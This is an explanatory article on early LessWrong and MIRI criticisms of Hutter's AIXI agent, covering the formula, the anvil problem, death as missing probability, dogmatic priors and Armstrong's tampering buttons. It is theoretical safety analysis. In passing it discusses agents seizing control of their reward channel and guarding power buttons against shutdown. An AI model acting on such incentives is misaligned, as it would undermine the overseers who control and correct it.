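# Early LessWrong and MIRI criticisms of AIXI, 2008–2013

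## What AIXI is and who was criticizing it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It specifies which action an agent with unlimited computing power should take next, given any stream of experience, to collect the most reward. Hutter (2000) first stated it in full in a technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the name joins AI to the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the weighting of hypotheses central to the definition.

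Nobody can run AIXI, but people study it because it is specified so explicitly. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) call it the first model of intelligent behaviour across domains that is complete enough to support formal arguments about agents nobody can build yet. Between 2008 and 2013, a loose group of writers discussed AIXI as a model of such agents and criticized it. Most of them were associated with two blogs and a Californian nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Some held that an AIXI built as a physical machine would misjudge its own place in the world, perhaps badly enough to wreck itself. Others thought it would work as designed but pursue the wrong goal.

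### The interaction cycle and the choice rule

In each cycle $k$, the agent sends the environment an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The cycles continue until cycle $m$, where $m$ is the agent's lifetime. Rewards may be scarce. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives the example of a chess player who gets +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time.

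An agent that knew how its environment worked could search the tree of possible futures. AIXI starts without that knowledge, so it averages over every way the environment might work that a computer could simulate. Each hypothesis is an environment program, which reads the agent's actions and returns percepts that may depend on past actions but not on future ones. Before any experience, a program of length $n$ bits has a weight of $2^{-n}$, which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. This weighting is called the universal prior and goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs dominate at first, but every program starts with some weight, and a long one can come to dominate if the shorter ones predict incorrectly.

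With these parts the whole agent fits on a line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a fixed idealized computer that can run any program; $q$ is an environment program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that respond to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ with exactly the percepts $o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so any program that would have produced different ones is eliminated, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. The square brackets contain the reward still to come in one possible future. Further left, each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive and each $\max$ picks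 the best action at that point, in the order the cycles would unfold. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest value.

### Two levers and three programs

Suppose the agent has two levers, left and right, and runs for two cycles. The observation is always blank, so a percept is just a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose also, contrary to the real definition, that only three environment programs exist.

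| Program | Length | Weight | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | left pays 1, right pays 0 | left pays 1, right pays 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | left pays 0, right pays 1 | left pays 0, right pays 1 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | neither lever pays | left pays 1, right pays 0 |

If the agent pulls the left lever first and receives a reward of 1, the true program must be A. The agent would then pull left again and finish with a total of 2, which contributes 1/4 × 2 = 1/2. If the first reward is 0, B and C remain possible. Pulling right next would earn 1 if B is the true program (weight 1/8), and pulling left would earn 1 if C is (weight 1/16), so the agent would pull right, which contributes 1/8. Pulling left first is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

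If AIXI pulls the right lever first, a reward of 1 leaves only B. AIXI then pulls right again for a total reward of 2, which contributes 1/8 × 2 = 1/4. A reward of 0 leaves A and C, which both give a reward of 1 for pulling left in the second cycle, so that branch contributes 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. Pulling right first is therefore worth 1/4 + 5/16 = 9/16.

AIXI pulls left because that option scores 10/16 and the other scores 9/16. Dividing both scores by the total weight of the three programs, 7/16, turns them into expected rewards of about 1.43 and 1.29. The formula can leave this division out because it does not change which option scores higher.

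Suppose the reward is 0. Program A would have produced a reward of 1, so AIXI rules it out. B and C remain, with weights in the ratio two to one, which gives B a probability of 2/3. The expected reward is now 2/3 for the right lever and 1/3 for the left, so AIXI switches to the right lever.

The real AIXI does the same with infinitely many programs, and Hutter proved it Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that begins with some knowledge of Earth can easily beat AIXI on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* remarks that nobody should want to ride in a car that AIXI drives.

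### Why nobody can run it, and what AIXItl does instead

Some environment programs get stuck in a loop and never print their next percept. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow (this is the halting problem), so no procedure can finish adding up the weights. One can still estimate the sum, and improve the estimate by running more programs for longer. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI's action as approximable, meaning that this process eventually settles on the right answer, but extremely slowly and with no way to tell whether it has done so yet.

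Functions that such a process can approach are called limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an AIXI with an infinite horizon, under Hutter's original definition of value, is not limit computable. One difficulty they identify is that two actions may be exactly tied, which is hard to detect even though either action would do. Another is that the original definition counts only futures in which the percepts go on forever, a condition that no finite computation can check. With a fixed lifetime, as in the formula above, their bounds show that no ordinary algorithm can compute the exact agent, but leave open whether it is limit computable. An agent that accepts any action within some small ε of the best is limit computable with a fixed lifetime, and also with an infinite one if value is defined recursively instead.

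The looping programs also make AIXI's mixture a semimeasure instead of an ordinary probability measure. If the lever example includes a program D that pays 1 in the first cycle, whichever lever the agent pulls, and then prints nothing more, D's weight counts toward the one-percept history with reward 1 but toward no two-percept history. The probabilities of that first history's possible continuations therefore sum to less than the probability of the history itself. If $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the percepts begin with the string $x$, and $a$ runs over the possible next symbols, an ordinary probability measure satisfies $\nu(x) = \sum_a \nu(xa)$, while a semimeasure need only satisfy $\nu(x) \geq \sum_a \nu(xa)$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the missing probability to the possibility that the interaction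 stops. In the one-line formula, D contributes nothing, not even the reward it pays in cycle 1, because the innermost sum includes only programs that keep printing percepts up to cycle $m$.

Hutter also wanted a version that a computer could in principle run. He found that keeping the formula but admitting only short, fast environment programs is useless in practice, because the agent still searches the tree of futures by brute force, and a chess player who does that in reasonable time plays very badly. His alternative, AIXItl, searches over agents rather than environments. Its candidates are programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, a candidate outputs an action and a number $w$, an estimate of the future reward it will earn.

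A program that printed an enormous $w$ every time would win every comparison, so AIXItl uses only programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward. Before the first cycle, it generates every string up to a certain length $l_P$ and checks whether the string is a valid proof, in a fixed logical system, that some program's $w$ never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal prior. It keeps only programs that have such a proof and are at most $l$ bits long. In every cycle, it runs all the remaining programs, stops any that exceed $t$ steps and sets their $w$ to 0, and takes the action of the program with the highest $w$.

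The proof search takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle afterwards takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$. For 100-bit programs, $2^l$ already exceeds $10^{30}$. Hutter proved that AIXItl always reaches at least as high a $w$ as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its value. He acknowledges that a program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high $w$, or might make sound estimates that have no short proof of their soundness.

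### Actions come from outside

Each of the three lever programs takes the agent's pull as an input, and none of them works out which lever the agent will pull. The same is true of every hypothesis AIXI has. In the notation of the later literature, a hypothesis is written $\nu(e_1 \ldots e_k \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_k)$, with percepts $e$ on the left of the double bar and actions $a$ on the right. It assigns probabilities to percepts given actions, but not to actions.

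Most of the objections attack AIXI's separation of the agent from its environment. Hutter models the two as Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The environment can alter the agent's memory or interrupt its calculation only through the percepts the agent reads. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is running their brain.

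A Cartesian agent is defined as being outside its environment and interacting with it only through actions and percepts. An embedded agent is computed by a physical part of the world, as any agent an engineer could build would be. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* objects that a working copy of AIXItl would be a physical object exposed to its surroundings in many ways, but its hypotheses allow for interaction only through sensory bits and action bits.

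Hutter's papers describe AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but by this he means that the agent and the environment exchange actions and percepts. He did consider the agent's body, which he treated as one more thing to learn about through the percepts. A robot whose battery goes flat receives no further reward, and it has too little time to learn this before it happens, so Hutter would give it built-in reflexes or a protected childhood. The critics doubted that AIXI could learn the relevant fact about its body at all if none of its hypotheses can represent it.

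The objections about reward depend much less on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. An agent that maximizes a number has a motive to tamper with whatever produces that number, whether or not its hypotheses include its own hardware.

### The critics and where they wrote

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. From 2009 he wrote on LessWrong, a community site that grew out of the blog and let readers publish their own posts. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its relations with Hutter's school were not especially hostile. Hutter lists an award from the institute among the honours for the measure of intelligence that he and Shane Legg derived from AIXI.

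Most of the objections appeared as comments or short posts. The anvil problem, for example, comes from a comment Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Paul Christiano later opened *AIXI and Existential Despair* with what people had "observed on Less Wrong", as if it were already common knowledge. The more recent Alignment Forum sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* still refers to AIXI's "informally-stated limitations" and aims to make them rigorous.

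The main exceptions were papers for the Artificial General Intelligence conferences, several of which Muehlhauser and Hibbard survey. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed agents that can take control of their own inputs, and Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value. In 2012 Orseau and Ring wrote two more papers, on agents whose memory or computation the environment can affect.

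Some of the arguments predate the blogs. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, replied to Hutter's invitation to debate the theory on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In 2003 Yudkowsky argued on the AGI mailing list that AIXItl would lose reward in situations resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma because it cannot reason about itself. Others on that list worried about how much computation the theory would require, and Hutter's website preserves some of the exchange as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One poster complained that the "constant factors" hid the work of trying every other program first, while another guessed that the exponent would be small enough for human-level AI on silicon.

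People on the mailing lists also discussed goals, including in a 2005 remark about control of the reward. On SL4, a list for futurists, a correspondent complained that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program, had inherited a problem from AIXI. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was real and added that journal referees were unlikely to point it out. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers* that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem with training an AI by reinforcement.

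Commenters tend to leave out their assumptions, and in arguments about AIXI the most trouble comes from not saying which agent they mean. Christiano specified "a physical, approximate implementation of AIXI". Many others wrote only "AIXI", although the agent in Hutter's formula is uncomputable and has no hardware to damage.

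## The anvil: would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

### What Yudkowsky claimed

In a 2008 comment, Yudkowsky responded to an Overcoming Bias reader who had said that AIXItl could be made into a working AI given enough computing time. He called this a common claim, and a false one. His best-known reason, which now has its own Alignment Forum entry called "Anvil Problem", was that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". They would do it to test a hypothesis that the anvil brings reward, and they would see no danger because they cannot conceive of an outside event changing the computation that produces their choices. For the same reason, he added, AIXI could not understand drugs, let alone suicide.

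He also argued that a world with enough computing power for AIXItl would have enough for other programs as large as AIXItl, which AIXItl could not model. Cole Wyeth, replying many years later, thought this was very unlikely to stop AIXItl from working. Hutter's mixture can also contain probabilistic environments, so it can include a partly random model of a rival too complicated to simulate. Wyeth's example is an agent that keeps only the N simplest environments and updates on those. It gives more and more weight to whichever predicts best, even if none predicts perfectly. Such an agent might not quickly dominate a world that contained others like it, but it would still be a working AI.

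Yudkowsky also called AIXItl's theorem prover "magical", though it is well defined, if extremely slow. Wyeth agreed that the prover limits what can be guaranteed about AIXItl, which is sure to match only programs that come with the required proof. As far as he could remember, AIXItl is not one of those programs itself.

The anvil claim combines a premise about what AIXI can represent with a prediction about what it will do. AIXI values knowledge only as a means to reward, so it tries something new only if the expected reward, including whatever it could earn with the new knowledge, is higher than for the alternatives. Suppose a robot running AIXI earns 1/2 per cycle at its ordinary work and has ten cycles left, so continuing has an expected reward of 5. The robot assigns probability 1/10 to a hypothesis on which dropping the anvil raises the reward to 1 for all ten cycles, and 9/10 to a hypothesis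 on which the anvil wastes one cycle and changes nothing else. Dropping it then has an expected reward of 1/10 × 10 + 9/10 × 4.5 = 5.05, so the robot drops it.

If 1/10 of the probability moves from the harmless hypothesis to one on which all reward stops when the anvil lands, dropping the anvil is worth only 1/10 × 10 + 8/10 × 4.5 = 4.6, and the robot leaves it alone. The calculation doesn't depend on why the reward stops, so a hypothesis with a completely wrong explanation of the loss protects the robot as well as a correct one would, if it has enough weight.

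### What AIXI expects after its body is gone

Wei Dai argued in a later LessWrong thread that AIXI's leading hypothesis would predict no such loss. He was answering Tim Freeman, who had called the objection about AIXI's body "just wrong" and complained that nobody would engage seriously with his refutation.

Dai asked what the simplest environment program would be for an AIXI living in a universe whose physics a short program P computes. P simulates the whole universe but does not take actions as input or print percepts, so it needs connecting code to become one of AIXI's hypotheses. This code writes each action AIXI chooses into the simulated physics at the robot's output ports, overriding whatever the physics would have produced there. It also reads the robot's input ports and prints what it finds as the next percept. Dai named the combined program E and presumed that it was the simplest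 program to fit AIXI's experience.

In E, the robot's actions come from outside the simulation, and the connecting code sends them to the motors whatever state the robot's processor is in. If AIXI considers an action that would crush the processor, E predicts that the motors will keep responding to AIXI's actions and the camera will keep sending pictures. Dai added the condition that the ports must survive.

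That condition limits the argument more than the thread acknowledged. The argument covers an anvil that smashes the processor but misses the motors and the camera. An anvil that flattens the whole robot also destroys the ports, leaving the connecting code with nowhere to write and nothing to read. E's predictions then depend on the details of the code, which might print zeros, print noise from the wreckage or stop printing. If it prints zeros or stops, AIXI loses its reward, so it has a reason to avoid the anvil.

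Freeman thought that E was the wrong hypothesis. A physical AIXI would be complicated, and if P were too simple to contain one, AIXI would be right to conclude that its actions enter the world through some irregularity in the laws of physics. But an AIXI with an ordinary body could watch similar machines, study physics or inspect its own circuits, and find that the outputs of such machines follow from the physics. A hypothesis that overrides the physics at the ports would then contain unnecessary exceptions, and the universal prior penalizes every extra bit. AIXI would give hypotheses like E less weight but still take them into account as a risk.

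Dai replied that Freeman was talking about computable universes, whereas AIXI considers only programs that take its actions and return its percepts. Freeman accepted that a program must have code to handle the actions, but argued that a program that can compute them from the simulated hardware doesn't need to inject them into the physics. Dai answered that such a program predicts the same percepts whatever AIXI does, so it gives every action the same expected reward and doesn't affect which one AIXI chooses.

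The two levers show why. Add a fourth program to A, B and C, with a length of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, which pays 1 in both cycles whichever lever the agent pulls. It adds 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the score of each option. Pulling left first now scores 26/16 instead of 10/16, and pulling right first scores 25/16 instead of 9/16. The new program has more weight than the other three together, yet the difference between the options is still 1/16 and AIXI still pulls left. Freeman's hypothesis could in the same way hold most of AIXI's probability and leave the decision to E. (Christiano later argued that hypotheses that ignore the agent's actions can threaten sane behaviour all the same.)

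Freeman also argued, in a point Dai did not take up, that even if AIXI could only partly predict its outputs from the hardware it observed, it could use what it knew to describe them more briefly, and so gain some understanding of its place in the world. It would then expect that destroying itself would disconnect its outputs from the world. A program can behave this way if the code connecting AIXI's actions to the simulated world carries them out only while the simulated processor is intact.

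| Hypothesis | While the processor works | After something crushes only the processor | Effect on AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics plus connecting code (Dai's E) | AIXI's actions move the robot | AIXI's actions still move the robot | No reason to protect the processor |
| Physics that computes the robot's actions itself (Freeman) | The processor moves the robot | The robot stops | None, because every action scores the same |
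| Connecting code that depends on the processor | AIXI's actions move the robot | The robot stops | A reason to protect the processor |

Dai's objection does not apply to the program in the bottom row, because that program distinguishes between actions. In it, dropping the anvil leaves the robot unable to earn any more reward. It is an ordinary environment program, so AIXI gives it some weight. It is probably a little longer than E, since it has to state the condition, and no experience can distinguish the two until something damages the processor. If the condition takes five bits, the program has 1/32 of E's weight. But the hypothesis that the anvil brings a jackpot also has to state an exception, which makes it longer too. Whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on which exception is shorter and how much reward is at stake, and neither Dai nor Freeman had a way to calculate that. Freeman called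 the exchange useless and said that he should probably run some experiments in Python.

### Death as the end of percepts

Daniel Dewey located the problem in AIXI's planning. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox included his version in a 2012 chapter, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*, crediting a personal communication of August 2011. The Alignment Forum entry repeats it. AIXI calculates an action's value by assuming that it will choose the best action in every later cycle up to its horizon. Each later $\max$ in the formula stands for one of these choices. AIXI assumes this even for futures in which its earlier action has predictably wrecked or altered the machine that would make those choices.

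Wyeth thought this was pretty accurate but corrected it on one point. AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so it allows for percepts to stop, after which AIXI has no more choices to make. This matters only if one defines value recursively, cycle by cycle. Under that definition, program D from the lever example contributes the reward of 1 that it gives before stopping, which is a sensible way to value a short life. Hutter's older definition does assume that AIXI keeps choosing, so Wyeth allowed that the chapter might be outdated rather than mistaken.

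The missing probability became the basis of a formal theory of death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the probability of dying, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, as whatever is left over when one adds up the probabilities of all possible next percepts $e$:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)$$

If the environment sends no percept, the agent has no new history to respond to and the interaction stops. Martin and colleagues compared this with modelling death as a trap in which the agent receives the same percept for ever. Any environment can be converted to the second model by turning its missing probability into the probability of falling into such a trap, with a reward of 0 in every cycle. They proved that every policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) has the same value in both environments. AIXI therefore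 behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 for ever, although death is not part of its definition.

They conclude that an agent can reason about death effectively without an explicit representation of it. This weakens the link between Yudkowsky's premise and his prediction, because AIXI may have no notion of its own hardware and still treat a falling anvil as the start of an endless run of zero rewards.

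Whether zeros are bad depends on the other rewards. The robot that earns 1/2 per cycle with ten cycles left would give up 5 by dying. Subtract 1 from every reward, and it now loses 1/2 per cycle, so living costs it 5 and dying costs nothing. In most of reinforcement learning a shift like this has no effect on behaviour, because it changes the value of every future by the same amount. Here it does not apply to the futures that death cuts short. Martin and colleagues proved the consequences for AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start:

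- If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that means certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above 0.
- If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available.

They suggest that designers might use the second result as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a hard design problem.

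AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it learns only from the cycles it survives. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 1/10 in each cycle, and compare it with a safe twin that sends the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. The agent's chance of surviving a cycle is 0.9 in the true environment and 1 in the twin, so each survival multiplies the odds in favour of the true environment by 0.9. Odds that start even fall to about 1 to 194 after fifty cycles. Only the agent's death could count as evidence against the twin, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, for the actions it takes, goes to zero however high the true chance is.

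AIXI need not conclude that it is immortal, however. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and the dangerous environment and its safe twin predict the same outcomes for an agent that stays put, so their relative odds never change. An AIXI that begins by suspecting that anvils are deadly can keep that suspicion for as long as it leaves anvils alone. Surviving many lesser dangers weakens the suspicion, because each survival adds weight to the safe twin, in which nothing is deadly.

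These theorems assume that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, but none of those hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI's own hardware. The theorems also treat death as a single event, the end of the percepts, whereas Yudkowsky was equally concerned with drugs. A damaged or drugged machine may still receive percepts while sending out actions that AIXI would never have chosen, and missing probability does not account for that.

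### Losses that cannot be won back

Yudkowsky also said in his comment that AIXI's mathematics treats the environment as "separably divisible", meaning that the agent gets a chance to win back anything it loses. A reader asked whether AIXI would therefore need to be able to restart the level to learn even Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a box stuck in a corner stays there.

The definition of AIXI does not assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. AIXI considers worlds in which one wrong move ends all reward, and it counts all the reward that move would lose, as the robot did when it left the anvil alone. Recoverability matters for theorems about how well AIXI performs. Hutter proved that in some classes of environments, an agent like AIXI eventually does as well as one that knew the true environment all along. Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions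 of Optimality* (2015) that this theorem does not extend to the class of all computable environments, because no policy can achieve that in all of them.

In one environment, opening the left door gives a reward of 1 forever, and opening the right door gives 0 forever. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door an agent opens first, it does as badly as possible in one of the two environments, and nothing it does later can change that.

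The guarantee does hold for an agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead over time. These are, roughly, worlds where the future depends only on the present state and the agent's actions, and where the agent can always return to any state it has left. This is more or less the condition that Yudkowsky described, and Sokoban violates it. AIXItl can still run on Sokoban, as another commenter pointed out about such environments in general, but the optimality results no longer hold.

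Irrecoverable losses also make Pareto optimality, the guarantee that Hutter proved for all computable environments, uninformative. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. If a rival policy does better than yours in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes your action and 0 forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse than you there. So no policy beats another everywhere, and even a policy of dropping an anvil in the first cycle is Pareto optimal.

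Traps can also make AIXI behave in almost any way. The universal prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Leike and Hutter use this to build a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy π and small number ε, they define an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2.

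As long as the agent follows π, ξ and the punishing environment predict the same percepts, so experience never changes their relative odds. Value runs from 0 to 1. Departing from π has value 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, which has probability only ε/(1+ε), so its expected value is less than ε. If following π is worth more than ε, AIXI follows π.

Let π be a policy that picks up an anvil and drops it in the tenth cycle. If ε is small enough, AIXI will follow any such policy for any fixed number of cycles. So AIXI drops the anvil under one universal prior and stays away from anvils for its first million cycles under another. Neither Yudkowsky's "will at some point" nor the opposite prediction follows from Hutter's formula alone. Leike and Hutter regard the universal machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for a natural one.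 In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist.

They explain these failures by a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward before it has learned much, so it keeps the biases it started with. This fits badly with the idea that AIXI would drop an anvil on itself just to see what happens. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value is guaranteed to go to zero in every computable environment. But to explore, BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by getting stuck in a trap where the best available policy is simple and earns very little. The anvil therefore seems a greater threat to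 BayesExp than to AIXI.

### Pain and careful training

Some defenders of AIXI said that the anvil problem had nothing to do with self-knowledge, because any agent that learns by trial and error, including a human, can make a fatal mistake before it has learned better. Critics answered that people avoid death without having experienced it, because they see what happens to others and expect the same to happen to them. AIXI can do some of this. It can learn that the cameras of crushed robots send no pictures, and since its own percepts come from one particular camera, it can expect them to stop if that camera is crushed. It has more trouble with its processor, because E does not connect the choice of actions with the processor's condition.

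According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argued that people believed for centuries that their minds were immaterial souls, and mostly got along fine. But those people could feel pain, which protected them whatever they believed about the soul. Some people who cannot feel pain blind themselves, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on infected sores until they lose a leg.

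Engineers could also give AIXI pain by fitting the robot with sensors that lower its reward when something damages it or is about to. AIXI would receive these signals long before it understood them, and would learn to avoid whatever causes them. This is much easier than building a sense of self into the prior, for example by stipulating that all reward ends unless certain parts of the world survive. Wyeth considers such a stipulation very hard to put into mathematics, because someone would have to define those parts and their survival for an agent that does not assume our laws of physics.

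Trainers could go further and reduce the reward whenever AIXI began to lift an anvil. Critics objected that this teaches AIXI what its programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. One defender suggested that parents teach their children the same way. The comparison is fair for familiar dangers such as anvils, but AIXI has to generalize from its training to handle a danger that nobody foresaw. The simplest rule that fits the training may be that reward falls when the trainers disapprove, which would not help AIXI avoid a danger the trainers have not noticed.

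Pain also depends on hardware that AIXI can damage. Another participant in the thread with Dai and Freeman imagined an AIXI that digs into its own brain with its mining claws. If the digging hurt, AIXI would stop. But AIXI might instead tear out the circuits that inhibit it and find that very rewarding.

Wyeth had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. He suggested that AIXI might protect its hardware without identifying with it. An approximation of AIXI could form many accurate beliefs about the computer it runs on, and might work out that the computer is pursuing the same reward it is. It would then have reason to defend the computer as an ally. This suggestion fails if AIXI trusts E, where the connecting code overrides whatever the processor sends to the motors. The computer would then have no influence, so AIXI would have no reason to defend it as an ally. For the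 suggestion to work, AIXI must have seen the processor make a difference. Wyeth has since proposed a modified AIXI that could learn this from harmless tampering with its actions.

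## Tampering with AIXI's power, memory and algorithm

An anvil would wreck the machine the first time it fell, so AIXI would have little chance to learn from it. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked with Daniel Dewey and Owain Evans on interference that AIXI would survive. In a LessWrong post he described four buttons that tamper with the machine and asked what AIXI would notice after someone pressed each one. He concluded that it would learn to guard some of them and ignore the others.

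### A machine that makes Grues

Armstrong's agent tries to have as many Grues as possible, a Grue being an arbitrary made-up object. Its utility is the number of Grues summed over time, with some cutoff or discount. In each time step it observes the time and the number of Grues, then outputs some bits. If the first bit is 1, a new Grue appears, and if it is 0, a Grue disappears. The agent has run long enough to have learned this.

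Yudkowsky objected that this agent is not AIXI, which maximizes the reward in its percepts. Grues can matter to AIXI only as hidden variables in a program that predicts those percepts. A person could send it rewards based on the number of Grues, but AIXI would take control of the rewards from that person if it could. Yudkowsky added that he could not check Armstrong's reasoning, because it left out what happens to the sequence of numbers AIXI is predicting.

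One can repair the set-up by having a person reward AIXI for Grues and assuming that AIXI cannot access the controls. Each button then needs to be reconsidered, because AIXI values Grues only for their effect on its later rewards.

### Switching the power off

The first button turns the agent off for one time step. The agent doesn't experience being off, so its clock reads *n* and then *n* + 2, as if the universe had jumped forward. Armstrong noted that this makes no difference to an agent that counts Grues only when it can observe them. But he expected some unattended Grues to decay or be stolen during the gap, so the agent would come to see the button as harmful and stop people from pressing it. It might also learn to avoid power surges and hard knocks, and so protect itself without "realising" what it is.

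AIXI counts only the rewards it receives, and its lifetime is a number of cycles, so skipping a time step doesn't directly reduce its total reward. Suppose it has ten cycles left and receives 1 for every new Grue. It expects a total of 10 whether or not someone presses the power button, so it has no reason to guard it. Suppose instead that the reward in each cycle is a hundredth of the number of Grues in existence, and that two Grues vanish whenever the power is off. A press would then lower the reward by 0.02 in each of the ten cycles, or 0.2 in all, and AIXI will guard the button if that takes little effort. If somebody added Grues during each outage, AIXI would press the button itself.

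Armstrong's conclusion therefore holds for a reward maximizer if outages lower its later rewards. Short outages could also lead AIXI to avoid long ones, because the hypothesis that more Grues vanish during longer outages is a short program that fits the evidence. However, AIXI can never have experienced a permanent outage, just as it can never have experienced death.

### Reversing the algorithm

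The second button flips the agent's utility function or reverses its decision algorithm. Armstrong treated these as the same change, since in both cases the machine outputs 0 where it would have output 1. He argued that the agent has no reason to stop anyone from pressing this button, because in its memory a Grue appeared after every 1 and disappeared after every 0, whether or not the button was down. It would care about the button only indirectly, for example if people treated it differently while the button was down.

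One commenter thought that any effective agent would notice the number of Grues falling after each press. Armstrong answered that the agent already knows the number fell because it output the bit that destroys Grues, but it doesn't know or care why it output that bit. Another commenter suggested that AIXI might believe in an entity that makes or destroys Grues depending on the position of a switch, and might protect the switch without knowing that the entity was itself. But this hypothesis computes the machine's actions itself, so it does not affect which action AIXI chooses, as Dai had told Freeman.

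The argument also applies if AIXI values Grues only for the reward they earn. Suppose AIXI again has ten cycles left and earns 1 for every new Grue. If it spends the first cycle covering the button, it earns nothing in that cycle and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. If it leaves the button uncovered, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it after the first cycle, and the machine will then destroy Grues for the other nine. The true expected reward is therefore 1 + 1/2 × 9 = 5.5. AIXI calculates 10 because it assumes that it will go on choosing the best action, so it leaves the button uncovered.

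### Erasing and altering memories

The third button erases the agent's memory. Armstrong thought AIXI could never learn that this was bad, because the erasure would remove the lesson too. At most, it might guard its memory indirectly, if some botched erasures left it with false memories and it had learned to avoid those.

This also holds for a reward maximizer. AIXI's formula computes each later choice from the full history up to that cycle, so AIXI plans as if it will remember everything. If an erasure meant that AIXI needed several cycles to rediscover which bit makes Grues, it wouldn't count the reward it would lose in those cycles, and it would agree to the erasure for an extra reward of 0.01.

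Armstrong was more optimistic about the fourth button, which changes a memory. He expected AIXI to notice an inconsistency, such as an extra Grue at a moment when it remembers not making one. Since AIXI takes its memories to be accurate, it would conclude that something very odd had happened in the world. It would look for the cause and try to make the oddity happen more often if it was good, or stop it if it was bad.

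Christiano doubted that AIXI would find any sign of tampering. If someone changes AIXI's memory so that a certain Grue never existed, then from the next step on AIXI considers only worlds in which that Grue never existed. Armstrong replied that he meant a less convincing forgery. AIXI might remember counting 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6 Grues, know of no way to make two at once, and have other evidence that the second 3 should have been a 4.

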